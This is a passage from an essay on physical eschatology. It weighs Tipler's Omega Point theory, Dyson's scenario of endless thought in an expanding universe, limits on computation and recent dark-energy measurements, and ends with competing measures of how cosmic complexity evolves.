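The first, in the 1986 book, was the final anthropic principle, which holds that intelligent information processing must arise somewhere in the universe and will then never disappear. The writer Martin Gardner mocked it as the Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle. Anthropic reasoning usually starts from the fact that we exist and infers that conditions in the universe must have allowed it. The final version also predicts that intelligence will last forever, which our existence doesn't support, since we could exist now even if everyone later died out.

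The second was the Eternal Life Postulate, the assumption that life goes on for ever. In the 1994 book Tipler called an assumption of this kind "the most beautiful, the most fruitful" and derived the rest of his theory from it.

The third put the same assumption into quantum theory. Tipler accepted the many-worlds interpretation, in which all the possible histories of the universe are real. The wave function, a mathematical object, determines which histories are possible and how much weight each one has. The equations alone don't fix the wave function, so cosmologists have to add a boundary condition, much as someone calculating the notes of a guitar string has to specify that its ends are held still. James Hartle and Stephen Hawking had proposed a condition on how the universe begins. Tipler instead proposed a condition at the end, requiring every history to finish in an Omega Point, with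 life surviving until then. Universes that recollapse before life can evolve, or that grow so large that life dies out, get no weight and don't exist. He suspected that this condition picks out a unique wave function, but could not prove it.

Tipler can legitimately assume that life survives, work out what the universe must then be like, and test the assumption by checking those predictions against observations. The reasoning becomes circular if he then uses the Omega Point as evidence that life will survive. Sandberg complained that Tipler often did something similar by dismissing dangers, such as a horizon that no one could remove or a quantum fluctuation that would wipe out life near the end, because they would contradict the boundary condition. Someone who already accepts the condition can reason this way, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept it.

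Everything therefore depends on the footprints, and to his credit Tipler said where to look for them.

### The predictions

In *The Omega Point as Eschaton* (1989), Tipler described his theory as falsifiable and listed four testable predictions. By 1994 there were six. The table compares the numerical predictions with later measurements.

| Quantity | Tipler's prediction in 1994 | Measured value |
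|---|---|---|
| Density of the universe, compared with the density that would make it flat | Higher by between 4 and 400 parts in a million | Equal to within a few parts in a thousand |
| Hubble constant, in kilometres per second per megaparsec | At most 45 | About 67 to 74 |
| Mass of the top quark | 185 ± 20 GeV | About 173 GeV |
| Mass of the Higgs boson | 220 ± 20 GeV | About 125 GeV |
| Variation in the temperature of the background radiation | Less than 6 parts in 100,000 | About 1 part in 100,000 |

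The density prediction is still untested because the predicted excess is too small for current measurements to detect. The temperature prediction was correct, but it is only an upper limit, and the COBE satellite measured the variation before the book came out.

The Hubble constant is the speed at which galaxies are moving apart for each megaparsec (about 3.3 million light-years) between them. A higher value means that the universe has taken less time to reach its present size. If gravity from matter has always been slowing the expansion, as Tipler assumed, then a value of 45 makes the universe at most about 14.5 billion years old, which leaves enough time for the oldest stars. With the measured values, the same calculation gives only 9 or 10 billion years, so the oldest stars would be older than the universe. Tipler acknowledged in a note that a high Hubble constant would rule out his theory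 for this reason. Cosmologists have since resolved this age conflict with dark energy, but dark energy also removes the main reason for expecting a collapse.

Tipler's predictions of the two particle masses rest on life's need to slow the collapse. Computers made of atoms stop working when the radiation around them reaches roughly ten thousand degrees or more. Before then, life would have to transfer its information into waves that fill the universe, and this would require enough time for light to circle the universe several times. Tipler hoped that life could gain this time by using shear to alter the Higgs field, which fills space and gives many particles their mass. Altering the field would release a repulsive force that would slow the collapse. The effect would be strongest if the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the field, were as heavy as possible. Tipler therefore predicted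 the largest mass it could have without making empty space unstable. The same calculation gave a mass for the top quark, the heaviest known particle.

In 1995, physicists at Fermilab found the top quark, with a mass in the range Tipler had predicted. This was a modest success at best, because earlier experiments had already narrowed down the possible masses and, as Tipler noted, two other theories gave the same value. His top quark and Higgs masses come from a single point on one graph, where the Higgs mass is at its maximum. In 2012, physicists at the Large Hadron Collider found a Higgs boson with little more than half the mass he had predicted. That point is therefore wrong, so the top quark's mass can't count as evidence for the reasoning he used to choose it.

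The failed Higgs prediction depended on one proposed way of moving information out of atoms, and on the odd step from "a heavier Higgs boson would help life" to "the Higgs boson is as heavy as it can be". Tipler could drop both and keep the Omega Point. The Hubble constant is a more serious problem, because that prediction comes directly from the kind of universe the theory requires.

### Could life cause the collapse?

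After astronomers discovered in 1998 that the universe's expansion is speeding up, Tipler kept the Omega Point but now argued that life would cause the collapse.

In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler accepted that evolutionary biology gives no reason to expect intelligence to survive indefinitely, since most species have died out and left no descendants. He argued instead from unitarity, a rule of quantum mechanics which implies that information never disappears. Black holes would break this rule if they had time to evaporate, he argued, so the universe must collapse before they do, and without event horizons. He held that only life could steer such a collapse, and concluded that the laws of physics require life to survive. He attributed the accelerating expansion of the universe to the excess of matter over antimatter, and suggested that life could stop the acceleration by converting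 matter into energy on a cosmic scale.

This argument is bolder than the one in the 1994 book, because survival is now a conclusion instead of an assumption, but each step is doubtful. Many physicists now think that information does get out of an evaporating black hole, in which case unitarity holds without intelligent intervention. If two accepted theories really did conflict, the usual explanation would be that one of them is incomplete. It would be very strange if engineers were instead guaranteed to appear and prevent the conflict. Standard cosmology also doesn't link the excess of matter over antimatter to the acceleration of the universe's expansion.

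Tipler went further in comments he inserted into an online copy of a chapter by the physicist David Deutsch. He wrote that if humans declined to guide the universe to the Omega Point, other intelligent beings would do so, and would evolve for the purpose if necessary. He defined a miracle as an event that looks wildly improbable but is certain to happen because the Omega Point requires it, and gave the evolution of intelligent life as a possible example. This addition makes the theory much harder to test than the quantitative version, because almost any setback in the history of life is compatible with it.

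### Deutsch's defence and change of mind

Tipler's 1994 book had a hostile reception. Birtel, who assessed both Tipler and his critics, described responses that ranged "from outrage to incredulity". George Ellis, who co-wrote a standard work on spacetime with Hawking, reviewed the book in *Nature* and called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". The philosopher Graham Oppy describes the review as "extremely savage" in his essay *Colonising the Galaxies*. Ellis thought that Tipler's imagination had escaped the normal constraints of science and philosophy. That criticism is fair for the chapters on heaven, but the calculations about shear and communication are ordinary physics and need to be judged separately.

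In *The Ends of the Universe*, Deutsch (1997) thought that Tipler's exaggerated claims had led people to reject a valuable idea along with the theology. He rebuilt the argument on what he called the Turing principle, that it is physically possible to build a universal computer that could simulate any physically possible environment. Such a computer must have no upper limit on its memory or number of steps. Deutsch believed that only an Omega Point universe could provide this, so he inferred that we live in one. He added that steering the collapse would require a constant supply of new knowledge, and therefore intelligent beings, until the end.

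Deutsch considered the objection that nobody has ever seen a computer take more than a finite number of steps. He answered that scientists should take their best theories seriously even in extreme conditions, and that no rival theory of computation sets a limit. This seems hasty, because the mathematical theory of computation sets no limit only by defining its machines to have unlimited tape. Whether unlimited tape could physically exist is a question for cosmology. Even if such a computer is possible, it might not exist in our universe. Deutsch recognized this difficulty. In the many-worlds picture, "possible" might mean that a universal computer exists in every universe or only in some of them. He and Tipler both chose "every", but Deutsch admitted that the principle was not yet understood well enough to settle the matter.

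Deutsch rejected most of the theology. He pointed out that when Tipler says the Omega Point knows everything, Tipler can only mean that for each knowable fact, someone learns it before the end and never forgets it, because no being exists at the final point. Tipler replied that the square root of 2 is also only the limit of a series of fractions, and is no less real than they are. But unlike a number, a mind presumably has to exist at some time, or it couldn't know anything.

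Deutsch also doubted that we can predict what such beings would want. He imagined a medieval master builder who correctly foresaw modern engineering and concluded that there would be mile-high cathedrals by the year 2000. The builder would have misjudged what we wanted to build. Similarly, people near the Omega Point might be able to resurrect the dead but not want to. Tipler answered that a mile-high cathedral would still cost too much today, and that someone would eventually build one.

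In 1997 Deutsch thought that the Omega Point theory should be the prevailing theory of the future of spacetime until an experiment or observation refuted it. By 2011, in *The Beginning of Infinity*, he considered it "ruled out by observation". He had argued that computation has no physical limit, that only an Omega Point universe allows unlimited computation, and that ours must therefore be such a universe. If that conclusion is false, then either computation has a limit or another kind of universe also allows unlimited computation. Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, argued that computation does have a limit, and found that the accelerating expansion of the universe could itself impose one.

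## Could an expanding universe reach such a state?

Twenty-five years before Krauss and Starkman published that limit, Freeman Dyson argued that there was none, even without a Big Crunch. *Time without end* (Dyson 1979) describes a universe that expands forever while gravity slows the expansion. Dyson concluded that living things there could have an unlimited number of thoughts on a limited supply of energy. He complained that other physicists wrote about the remote future in an "apologetic or jocular style", and he treated it as a matter for calculation. His paper largely founded physical eschatology, the study of the far future and what life could do in it.

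### Thinking slowly in the cold

In Dyson's universe, minds cool down with their surroundings and think more and more slowly, almost the reverse of what happens in Tipler's.

Dyson had to assume that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain, not its material. If consciousness required flesh and blood, life would always need warmth and liquid water and would die out when its galaxy ran out of fuel. Otherwise, life could move into something that works in extreme cold. He suggested a vast cloud of electrically charged dust grains, an idea he took from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle.

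He also assumed a "biological scaling hypothesis". Suppose someone copies a creature that lives at 300 K, roughly room temperature, but halves every energy in the copy and puts it in surroundings at 150 K. According to the hypothesis, the copy will have the same experiences as the original, but they will take twice as long. Nobody can test this at present, but Dyson thought it plausible because, in quantum mechanics, a system's energies determine how fast it changes.

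The copy needs only a quarter of the power because it has half as many thoughts per second and each thought uses half as much energy, just as erasing a bit takes less energy at a lower temperature. Power is therefore proportional to the square of the temperature, so a society can make its energy last longer by cooling down.

A thinking creature has to radiate away its waste heat, which limits how far it can cool. Dyson calculated that the maximum rate at which a fixed amount of matter can radiate heat falls as the cube of its temperature. When the temperature halves, the creature produces a quarter as much heat but can radiate only an eighth as much. For a society as complex as humanity, with as many electrons as there are in the Earth's biosphere, the heat produced equals the most it can radiate at about 10⁻²¹ K. The society can't run continuously at any lower temperature, so it uses energy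 at a fixed minimum rate until none is left.

Dyson's solution was hibernation. If the society sleeps most of the time but its radiators keep working, it produces heat only while awake and can radiate it away over the whole cycle. It can then go on cooling, provided it spends a smaller and smaller fraction of its time awake.

### Infinite thought on finite energy

Suppose that the working temperature falls as t⁻ᵅ, where t is the age of the universe, and that the fraction of time spent awake falls in the same way. The average rate of thought is proportional to the temperature times the waking fraction, which gives t⁻²ᵅ. Average power is proportional to the square of the temperature times the waking fraction, which gives t⁻³ᵅ. The totals over all future time are therefore

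subjective time ∝ ∫ t⁻²ᵅ dt and energy ∝ ∫ t⁻³ᵅ dt.

The integral of t⁻ᵖ to infinity is finite when p is greater than 1 and infinite otherwise. Unlimited thought therefore requires 2α to be no more than 1, and finite total energy use requires 3α to be more than 1. Any α between 1/3 and 1/2 meets both conditions. The background radiation in Dyson's universe eventually cools as 1/t, faster than the society does, so the society always has somewhere colder to send its heat.

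Dyson chose α = 3/8 as an example. Total subjective time then grows as the fourth root of the universe's age, so the universe must become sixteen times older for the total to double. The total grows without bound, but the energy used approaches a fixed limit.

To find that limit for humanity, Dyson started from a person who gives off about 200 watts at 300 K and has one "moment of consciousness" per second. Such a person produces about 10²³ bits of entropy per moment, and the human species about 10³³. A society of that complexity could live forever on 6 × 10³⁰ joules. Dyson compared this to eight hours of the Sun's output, though the Sun radiates that much in about four and a half hours. He estimated that a galaxy could support a society 10²⁴ times as complex.

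Like Tipler, Dyson wanted memory to grow without limit. A digital memory made from a fixed number of atoms has a maximum size, so he proposed an analog one, such as the angle between two stars. Observers could measure the angle to more digits as the universe expands, but the number of digits grows only as the logarithm of time. Each tenfold increase in the universe's age therefore adds the same small amount of memory.

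Even if all this works, Dyson's universe has no final state. He wrote that in it "history has no end". His society could stay at its original complexity forever, with longer and longer gaps between its thoughts. It would process an infinite amount of information in total, but the universe would never reach a state of maximum organisation.

### The broken alarm clock

The physicists Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (1999), accepted the scaling hypothesis for the sake of argument and attacked the hibernation. They had several objections that apply to any universe that expands forever:

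- Sleepers need an alarm clock. A clock that keeps time uses energy and can't run at arbitrarily low temperatures. Every clock also breaks eventually, and nobody would be awake to repair it.
- Cooling becomes harder. Once the wavelength of the heat radiation is much longer than the radiator, Dyson's formula fails and the radiator gives off almost nothing.
- The society loses thermal contact with its surroundings, because any object will receive only a finite number of photons from the background radiation in the whole of the future.
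- A finite system has a lowest energy level and a gap above it. When the temperature falls far below that gap, the system freezes and can't process anything.

Krauss and Starkman also considered reversible computers, which save energy by never erasing anything. But without erasure, a society with finite memory could only reshuffle the same data forever, and they did not think this deserved to be called life.

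A society with infinite energy wouldn't need to ration it, so they asked whether anyone could collect that much. They concluded that no one could, because a machine that attracts matter by gravity has a limited reach and the background radiation thins out too quickly. This rules out the easier option of living without rationing, but it doesn't weaken Dyson's argument, which needs only a finite supply.

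Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, replied that both sides could be right. He conceded that digital life must end, because it stores information in separate states with fixed energy gaps between them. Analog life such as Hoyle's cloud might not end, because the cloud has no fixed gap and so never freezes. It can expand as it cools, and the number of quantum states available to each grain then rises as the 3/2 power of the cloud's size. A cloud that becomes 100 times wider gives each grain 1,000 times as many states, or about ten more bits.

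I think this answers the objection about energy gaps, at least in principle. Dyson's essay doesn't address the alarm clock, and nobody knows how such a cloud would think. He described the dispute as unfinished and said he expected new arguments. But the reply also requires the cloud to be able to grow forever and the universe to cool forever, and neither is possible with a cosmological constant.

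### A lowest temperature and a horizon

In Dyson's universe, more and more galaxies come into view, and he calculated that the sky would always be just filled with them. Under a cosmological constant, galaxies instead pass out of view. They move away at speeds that stay in fixed proportion to their distance, so beyond a certain distance they recede faster than light. Krauss and Starkman put this horizon at about 18 billion light-years. No signal that leaves a galaxy beyond it will ever reach us.

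Galaxies nearer than that will cross the horizon too, unless gravity binds them to our own. About every 150 billion years, the expansion will stretch the light from everything outside our local supercluster by another factor of 5,000. After a little more than two trillion years, even the most energetic gamma rays from those galaxies will have wavelengths longer than the horizon is wide.

The horizon also gives off faint radiation, as a black hole's horizon does. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) gives the horizon's temperature as about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K and estimates that the background radiation left over from the Big Bang will cool below this in about 1.4 trillion years. From then on, nothing can get colder than the horizon without a refrigerator, which uses energy.

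This invalidates Dyson's calculation, in which total energy use stays finite only because the energy needed for each thought falls toward zero. If the temperature stops falling, every thought requires some minimum energy, so infinitely many thoughts require infinite energy. The horizon's radiation cannot serve as fuel, because cooling an object below the radiation's temperature takes more energy than the object can yield as it warms up again. *Time without end* appeared nineteen years before astronomers discovered the acceleration, and *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites Dyson for the point that his scenario fails if the acceleration continues.

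The horizon may also limit the number of states that our part of the universe can be in. *Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* treats the entropy of the horizon as an absolute upper bound on information if dark energy is constant, and *The problem of what exists* puts this bound at about 10¹²² bits. The number of possible states would then be finite, so a computer that ran forever inside the horizon would eventually have to repeat itself. This bound is less certain than the lowest temperature, because it comes from applying the area version of Bekenstein's limit to the whole region inside the horizon, and physicists have no complete theory of quantum gravity to check this against.

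### How large is the limit?

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd worked out what physics allows a computer of a given size to do. He started from a theorem that a system with average energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another at most 2E/πħ times per second. One kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules if all its mass counts as energy, so it can perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. If it fills one litre, it can store about 10³¹ bits. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise the total speed, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly.

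In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd then applied the same theorem to everything within the distance light could have travelled since the Big Bang. He found that this matter could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits. Including gravity might raise the storage to 10¹²⁰ bits. By comparison, he estimated that all the computers people had ever built had performed at most about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

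Lloyd's figures don't limit the total amount of computation possible in the future. A one-kilogram computer has a maximum speed, but it would perform infinitely many operations if it could run forever. The figure for the universe covers only the past, and it rises as the square of the universe's age. It is also an upper limit, the most that matter could have computed if all of it had been made into a computer. Lloyd remarks that if one calls the universe a computer, most of it is only computing its own behaviour.

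In 2004, Krauss and Starkman calculated how much energy a civilisation could ever collect. They imagined self-copying machines that spread out at almost the speed of light, convert the matter they find into radiation and beam it back. Radiation sent from more than halfway to the horizon would never arrive, so the civilisation could use only an eighth of the volume inside the horizon. On average, the expansion would also reduce the energy of the returning radiation to an eighth. The civilisation could therefore collect 1/64 of the energy inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

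Dividing this by the energy needed to erase one bit at the lowest possible temperature gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for all future time. Computing on the spot and sending back only the results would yield about a sixth as much. A quantity that starts at one reaches 10¹²⁰ after about 400 doublings, which would take about 600 years if computing power doubled every 18 months. Krauss and Starkman therefore concluded that no civilisation could keep up such growth for more than 600 years.

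The calculation assumes that processing each bit takes as much energy as erasing it. A reversible computer could perform many more steps with the same energy, so 10¹²⁰ is a limit on erasures. But such a computer must still erase bits to correct its errors, and if its memory is finite, it must eventually run out of new states.

### Is it worth waiting?

If computation takes less energy in the cold, a patient civilisation might save its energy for later. Anders Sandberg, the transhumanist who had criticised Tipler in the 1990s, and his colleagues proposed this in 2017 as an explanation for why we see no aliens. Older civilisations may have taken over large regions of space, then become dormant until the universe cools. Sandberg's team called this aestivation, the word for an animal's dormancy through a hot summer.

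The background radiation is now at about 3 K, roughly 10³⁰ times hotter than the final temperature, so a civilisation that waited could eventually erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits per joule as it can today. Sandberg and colleagues calculated that the mass of the Earth, converted to energy in that era, could power more computation than the mass of the whole observable universe converted now. In Dyson's universe, a civilisation could always compute more by waiting longer, so a perfectly patient one would never start. A lowest temperature removes this paradox, because waiting brings no further gain once the universe has reached it.

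The results would come very slowly. A civilisation that used the ordinary matter of a supercluster at 10⁻⁸ K could perform about 10⁹³ erasures. It would use as much power as one large modern power station, and a message would take 326 million years to cross it. Its fuel would last for more than 10⁴⁴ years, but atoms may not last that long, since some theories predict that protons decay. Near the lowest temperature, the civilisation could perform 10¹¹⁵ erasures, but each would cause a pause of about 100 quadrillion years.

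Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argued that waiting gains nothing at present. They pointed out that erasing a bit means moving its entropy somewhere else, and that the entropy can go into anything that isn't yet in equilibrium instead of into the background radiation.

Suppose a civilisation has a hot block of metal and a cold one. It can run an engine on the temperature difference and use it to push unwanted entropy from its memory into the cold block until the two blocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how much more entropy the two blocks can hold, so the temperature of the sky doesn't matter. Today's universe is full of such temperature differences, because stars are hot and space is cold.

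Waiting helps a civilisation once it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought that matter to one temperature. It can then exploit only the temperature difference between its matter and the background. If its matter is 100 times hotter than the background, waiting until the ratio is a million allows about 10,000 times as many erasures. Using each small difference as it appears yields almost nothing extra. The reply therefore supports a version of Sandberg's idea, but only for the very end, and it makes visible expansion more attractive in the meantime.

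The dispute is about when to compute, and neither side's argument depends on an infinite total. It also does not change Krauss and Starkman's figure, because they found the same number of bits by calculating the maximum entropy the collected energy could have.

### Is dark energy really constant?

The lowest temperature and the fixed horizon depend on dark energy staying constant, and since 2024 there have been signs that it may not. Many of them come from DESI, an instrument on a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a particular distance apart, now about 500 million light-years. Astronomers compare the apparent size of this spacing at different distances to work out how fast the universe was expanding at different times.

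In March 2025 the DESI team published results from nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars. According to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, the DESI data alone disagree with a cosmological constant by 2.3 sigma. The disagreement rises to 3.1 sigma with data from the background radiation, and to between 2.8 and 4.2 with supernovae as well, depending on the catalogue. Chance would produce a 3-sigma result about once in 370 tries. The usual standard for a discovery is 5 sigma, or less than once in a million.

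Results in 2026 have been mixed. Physicists describe dark energy by a number w, the ratio of its pressure to its density, which is exactly −1 for a cosmological constant. AstroArts' *ダークエネルギーサーベイで6年分のデータ解析完了* (2026) reports that the Dark Energy Survey found −1.12 from its own data, with an uncertainty of about 0.2, and −0.98 when combined with other data, with an uncertainty of about 0.02. Live Science's *'The dream has come true'* reports that two leading models fit the survey equally well. But both values of w come from models in which w never changes. If w had moved from below −1 to above it, its average could still be close to −1, so these results don't directly contradict DESI's.

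In August, Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) noted that a result from this year had moved part of the evidence back towards a constant dark energy. In September, Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reported further evidence that dark energy is changing, from a new catalogue of exploding stars. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling that she is very convinced the universe may be expanding differently than expected. The DESI team has now mapped more than 47 million galaxies and quasars and expects to publish the full analysis in 2027. For now, a changing dark energy seems a serious possibility but not an established fact.

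### Would a change bring infinity back?

If dark energy faded away, the horizon's temperature would fall towards zero and Dyson's calculation would hold again. The fading could be slow. Even if the expansion kept accelerating, a steady decline in its rate would remove the minimum temperature. Civilisations would still have only a finite supply of matter, but Dyson's calculation requires no more than that. They would also still face Krauss and Starkman's other objections, including the one about the alarm clock, so endless thought might still be impossible.

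Fading dark energy is not enough to make the universe collapse. In 2025 the physicists Hoang Nhan Luu, Yu-Cheng Qiu and Henry Tye proposed a model in which dark energy has two parts. One is the energy of an extremely light particle, which pushes the universe apart now but will weaken. The other is a negative cosmological constant, which pulls the universe together and will eventually be stronger than the push. With the values that best fit the observations, the universe stops growing in about 11 billion years and ends in a Big Crunch about 9 billion years later.

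Astronomers can observe only how dark energy behaved in the past, and several models that give the same past behavior predict different futures. In some, dark energy fades to zero, and in others it settles at a positive value. Predicting a crunch from a trend in w is somewhat like predicting infinite population from von Foerster's curve, although Luu, Qiu and Tye do propose a mechanism.

Even if they are right, a crunch would not by itself supply infinite computation. Dyson had already worked out the case of an even collapse, in which the temperature rises as τ⁻²ᐟ³, where τ is the time left. Subjective time is the integral of temperature, which stays finite as τ goes to zero, but the energy needed is the integral of temperature squared, which becomes infinite. Life would therefore need infinite energy to have a finite number of thoughts. Tipler avoided this result only by having life steer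 an uneven collapse.

The proposed crunch would restore the collapse that Tipler's theory needs, but it would come far too soon to produce his Omega Point, because life must first spread through the entire universe. In the model of Luu, Qiu and Tye, even a light signal that left Earth today could cover only a few tens of billions of light-years, measured in today's distances, before the crunch. Space is so nearly flat that the far side of a closed universe must be at least several hundred billion light-years away. If space is exactly flat and infinite, there is no far side to reach.

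Dark energy might also strengthen. Krauss and Starkman found that this would make the limits on future computation much tighter, because the horizon would get hotter with time.

### A very large number and infinity

At Dyson's rate of 10³³ bits per moment, a limit of 10¹²⁰ bits would still give a society as complex as humanity more than 10⁷⁹ years of subjective time. If "maximal information processing" means as much as physics permits, then a universe with a cosmological constant may well have such a maximum, and a sufficiently determined civilisation might get fairly close to it.

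But some things that are possible with infinite resources are impossible with any such number. Tipler hoped to resurrect the dead by simulating every possible person, which would include everyone who had ever lived. At his maximum of about 10⁴⁵ bits per person, the number of possible states is 2 to the power of 10⁴⁵. That number has about 3 × 10⁴⁴ digits, whereas Krauss and Starkman's limit has 121. A finite limit also rules out Deutsch's unlimited universal computer.

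The finite maximum is also a total of all the computation done over time, not a state of the universe at one moment. In an accelerating universe, a civilisation adds to this total for as long as its energy lasts, so the total is greatest once the last computation has finished. By then the energy has become waste heat at the lowest possible temperature, and information processing has stopped.

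## Does the universe tend towards greater organisation?

Whether the universe tends towards greater organisation depends on what "organisation" means, because the word can refer to several quantities and not all of them keep rising. The early universe was a hot, almost uniform plasma, and today's universe contains galaxies, forests and cities. Many people who expect a cosmic endpoint treat this history as a trend that will continue.

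### Entropy, capacity and organisation

A disk that can store a trillion bits has the same capacity whether it is blank, full of random digits or full of books. The disk full of random digits contains the most information, but it is not the best organised.

A physical system's information capacity depends on how many distinct states it can be in. Its entropy is greatest when all of those states are consistent with what we can observe from outside, so its maximum entropy, measured in bits, equals its capacity. Nobody can compute with a system at maximum entropy. It is like a disk full of random digits that no one can erase, because erasing requires energy differences and none are left. A universe in this state, which physicists call heat death, would have almost no organisation. So a claim that the universe is heading for "maximum information" may be true and still describe the opposite of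 the organised final state meant by the Singularity.

### Coffee and milk

When you pour milk into coffee, the entropy of the cup rises until the two are fully mixed. The cup is easy to describe at the start, when the milk lies on top, and at the end, when everything is the same pale brown. In between, it is full of swirls that take much longer to describe.

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, tried to measure how entropy and complexity change in a computer simulation of cream mixing into coffee. The simulation started with cream in the top half of a square grid and coffee in the bottom half. At each step, it swapped a randomly chosen pair of neighbouring, unlike particles. To estimate the entropy, they compressed the grid with gzip, a program that shrinks files by exploiting repetition, and recorded the file size. To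 estimate the complexity, they blurred the grid before compressing it, which removes random speckle but keeps larger patterns. They did the blurring by averaging nearby cells and sorting the averages into "mostly coffee", "mixed" and "mostly cream".

The entropy rose and levelled off, while the complexity rose and then fell. Doubling the length of the grid's sides roughly quadrupled the maximum entropy but only doubled the peak complexity.

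A second model, in which cream particles moved independently and could share a cell, seemed to show the same rise and fall in complexity, but only because of a measurement error. Cells near the boundary between two categories flickered from one to the other, which inflated the complexity measured with gzip. When Aaronson and his co-authors used seven categories and corrected for the flicker, the complexity of the independent particles stayed low throughout, as they also proved it should. After the correction, complexity rose and fell only when the particles interacted.

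Even there, they had no proof, because a compressed file gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description. A large file may just mean that gzip missed a pattern. The result also depends on the measure of complexity. Under a stricter measure called sophistication, the cup never becomes complex, because a short program can describe what it typically looks like at any moment.

Aaronson and colleagues suggest that the universe follows the same pattern, from a simple plasma through stars and planets to heat death in roughly 10¹⁰⁰ years. The coffee example leaves out gravity and life, so we can't use it to predict when the universe will be most complex. But it shows that a system can become more organised for a long time under the second law of thermodynamics and still end up with very little organisation. If the universe does the same, it will be most organised at some point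 between its simple beginning and heat death.

### Has complexity already peaked?

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks that our civilisation is now at its peak complexity. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022), he defines complexity as the rate at which entropy rises. He expects entropy to follow an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle, so complexity must rise and then fall.

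He cites the coffee simulation in support, but it also contains a counterexample. When the particles move independently, entropy still rises but complexity stays low. An explosion also produces entropy very quickly without creating much complexity. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) concedes that the relationship does not hold in general.

He bases his forecast on a list of milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. He assumes that they are all equally important and that each adds complexity in inverse proportion to the time until the next one. The Renaissance came 316 years before the Industrial Revolution on his list, and the Industrial Revolution came 123 years before the cluster that includes modern physics, electricity and cars. By his formula, the Industrial Revolution added about 2.6 times as much complexity as the Renaissance.

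Modis fitted two curves to these figures. The exponential curve predicted five new milestones between 2009 and 2021, and the bell-shaped curve predicted the next one in 2033. In the 2025 paper, he counts the arrival of AI in 2023 as the next milestone, which is fourteen years later than the exponential curve predicted and ten years earlier than the bell-shaped curve predicted. He now expects another around 2050 and longer gaps after that.

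One problem is that Modis is really measuring how often milestones occur. If they become rarer, each adds less complexity by his formula, but the total still rises towards a plateau. He gets a decline only because he uses the word "complexity" for the amount added and treats the running total as something like entropy. If his figures are right, they are evidence against an accelerating series of breakthroughs, but they don't show that the world is about to become simpler.

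### Energy flow from galaxies to brains

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson makes the most detailed numerical case for a long rise in complexity. *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (Chaisson 2012) measures complexity by energy rate density, the energy that flows through each unit of a system's mass every second. The table converts some of his figures to watts per kilogram.

| System | Watts per kilogram |
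|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| The most energy-hungry plants | 1 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Laptop | 28 |
| Human society | 50 |
| Car | 100 |
| Recent fighter jet | 8,200 |

The Sun's value is low because its enormous output is divided by an enormous mass. Chaisson also finds a rise within human history, from about 3 watts per kilogram for hunter-gatherers to 10 for early farmers and 200 for people in the most developed countries today. Systems that appeared later generally have higher values, and the increase has sped up.

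The main attraction of this approach is that energy is easier to measure than organisation, but a flow of energy is not the same thing as structure. A two-kilowatt kettle that weighs one kilogram scores 2,000, forty times as much as human society. The figure for society also depends on what is weighed. Chaisson divides all the energy people use by the mass of their bodies, leaving out their buildings, roads and machines. These weigh well over a thousand times as much as the people, so including them would give society a lower score than a plant. In a comment printed after Chaisson's chapter, Modis called the measure the best attempt at quantifying complexity he had seen, but doubted that anyone would accept that a jet engine is a thousand times more complex than a mammal.

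The graph also plots only the systems with the highest values at each stage. Nearly all the ordinary matter in the universe is still in stars and thin gas, and the later entries are all from Earth. As with Teilhard's law of complexity and consciousness, organisation could increase along the line that led to us without a general tendency towards it.

Chaisson finds that many individual systems rise quickly and then level off, and he describes the overall curve as the sum of many such S-shaped curves. He expects particular systems to plateau, but he doesn't claim that the overall trend leads to a final state of the universe. He sees no purpose in the rise and thinks the future depends too much on chance to extrapolate. The technological Singularity seems real and near to him, but he considers it one milestone among many, "neither more nor less significant" than the first stars, the origin of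 life, the Cambrian explosion or the birth of language.

### A law of increasing functional information

The astrobiologist Michael Wong, the mineralogist Robert Hazen and seven others found this account of energy incomplete and proposed a new law of nature. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that a universe could obey the second law by spreading out smoothly, without forming any structures. Our universe contains barriers that slow this process down. For instance, electrical repulsion between nuclei stops all the hydrogen from turning into iron at once, so stars can burn for billions of years. Under these conditions, some arrangements of matter last longer than others, and Wong's team regards this as a kind of selection that also occurs outside biology.

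To measure the result, they use functional information, which the biologist Jack Szostak introduced in 2003. If F is the fraction of all possible arrangements that do a particular job at least as well as the one in question, then

functional information = −log₂ F.

RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, is built from four kinds of unit, so there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible chains of ten units. If only one of them can do a given job, its functional information is 20 bits; if about a thousand can, it is 10 bits. Szostak tested the idea by selecting the RNA strands that stuck best to a target molecule, mutating them and selecting again. The functional information of the selected strands rose towards its theoretical maximum.

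Under the proposed law, functional information increases whenever many different configurations of a system undergo selection for some function. Wong and his colleagues apply it to the elements formed in stars, to living things and to minerals. The number of kinds of mineral has increased from about 20 in the oldest stardust to more than 5,900 on Earth.

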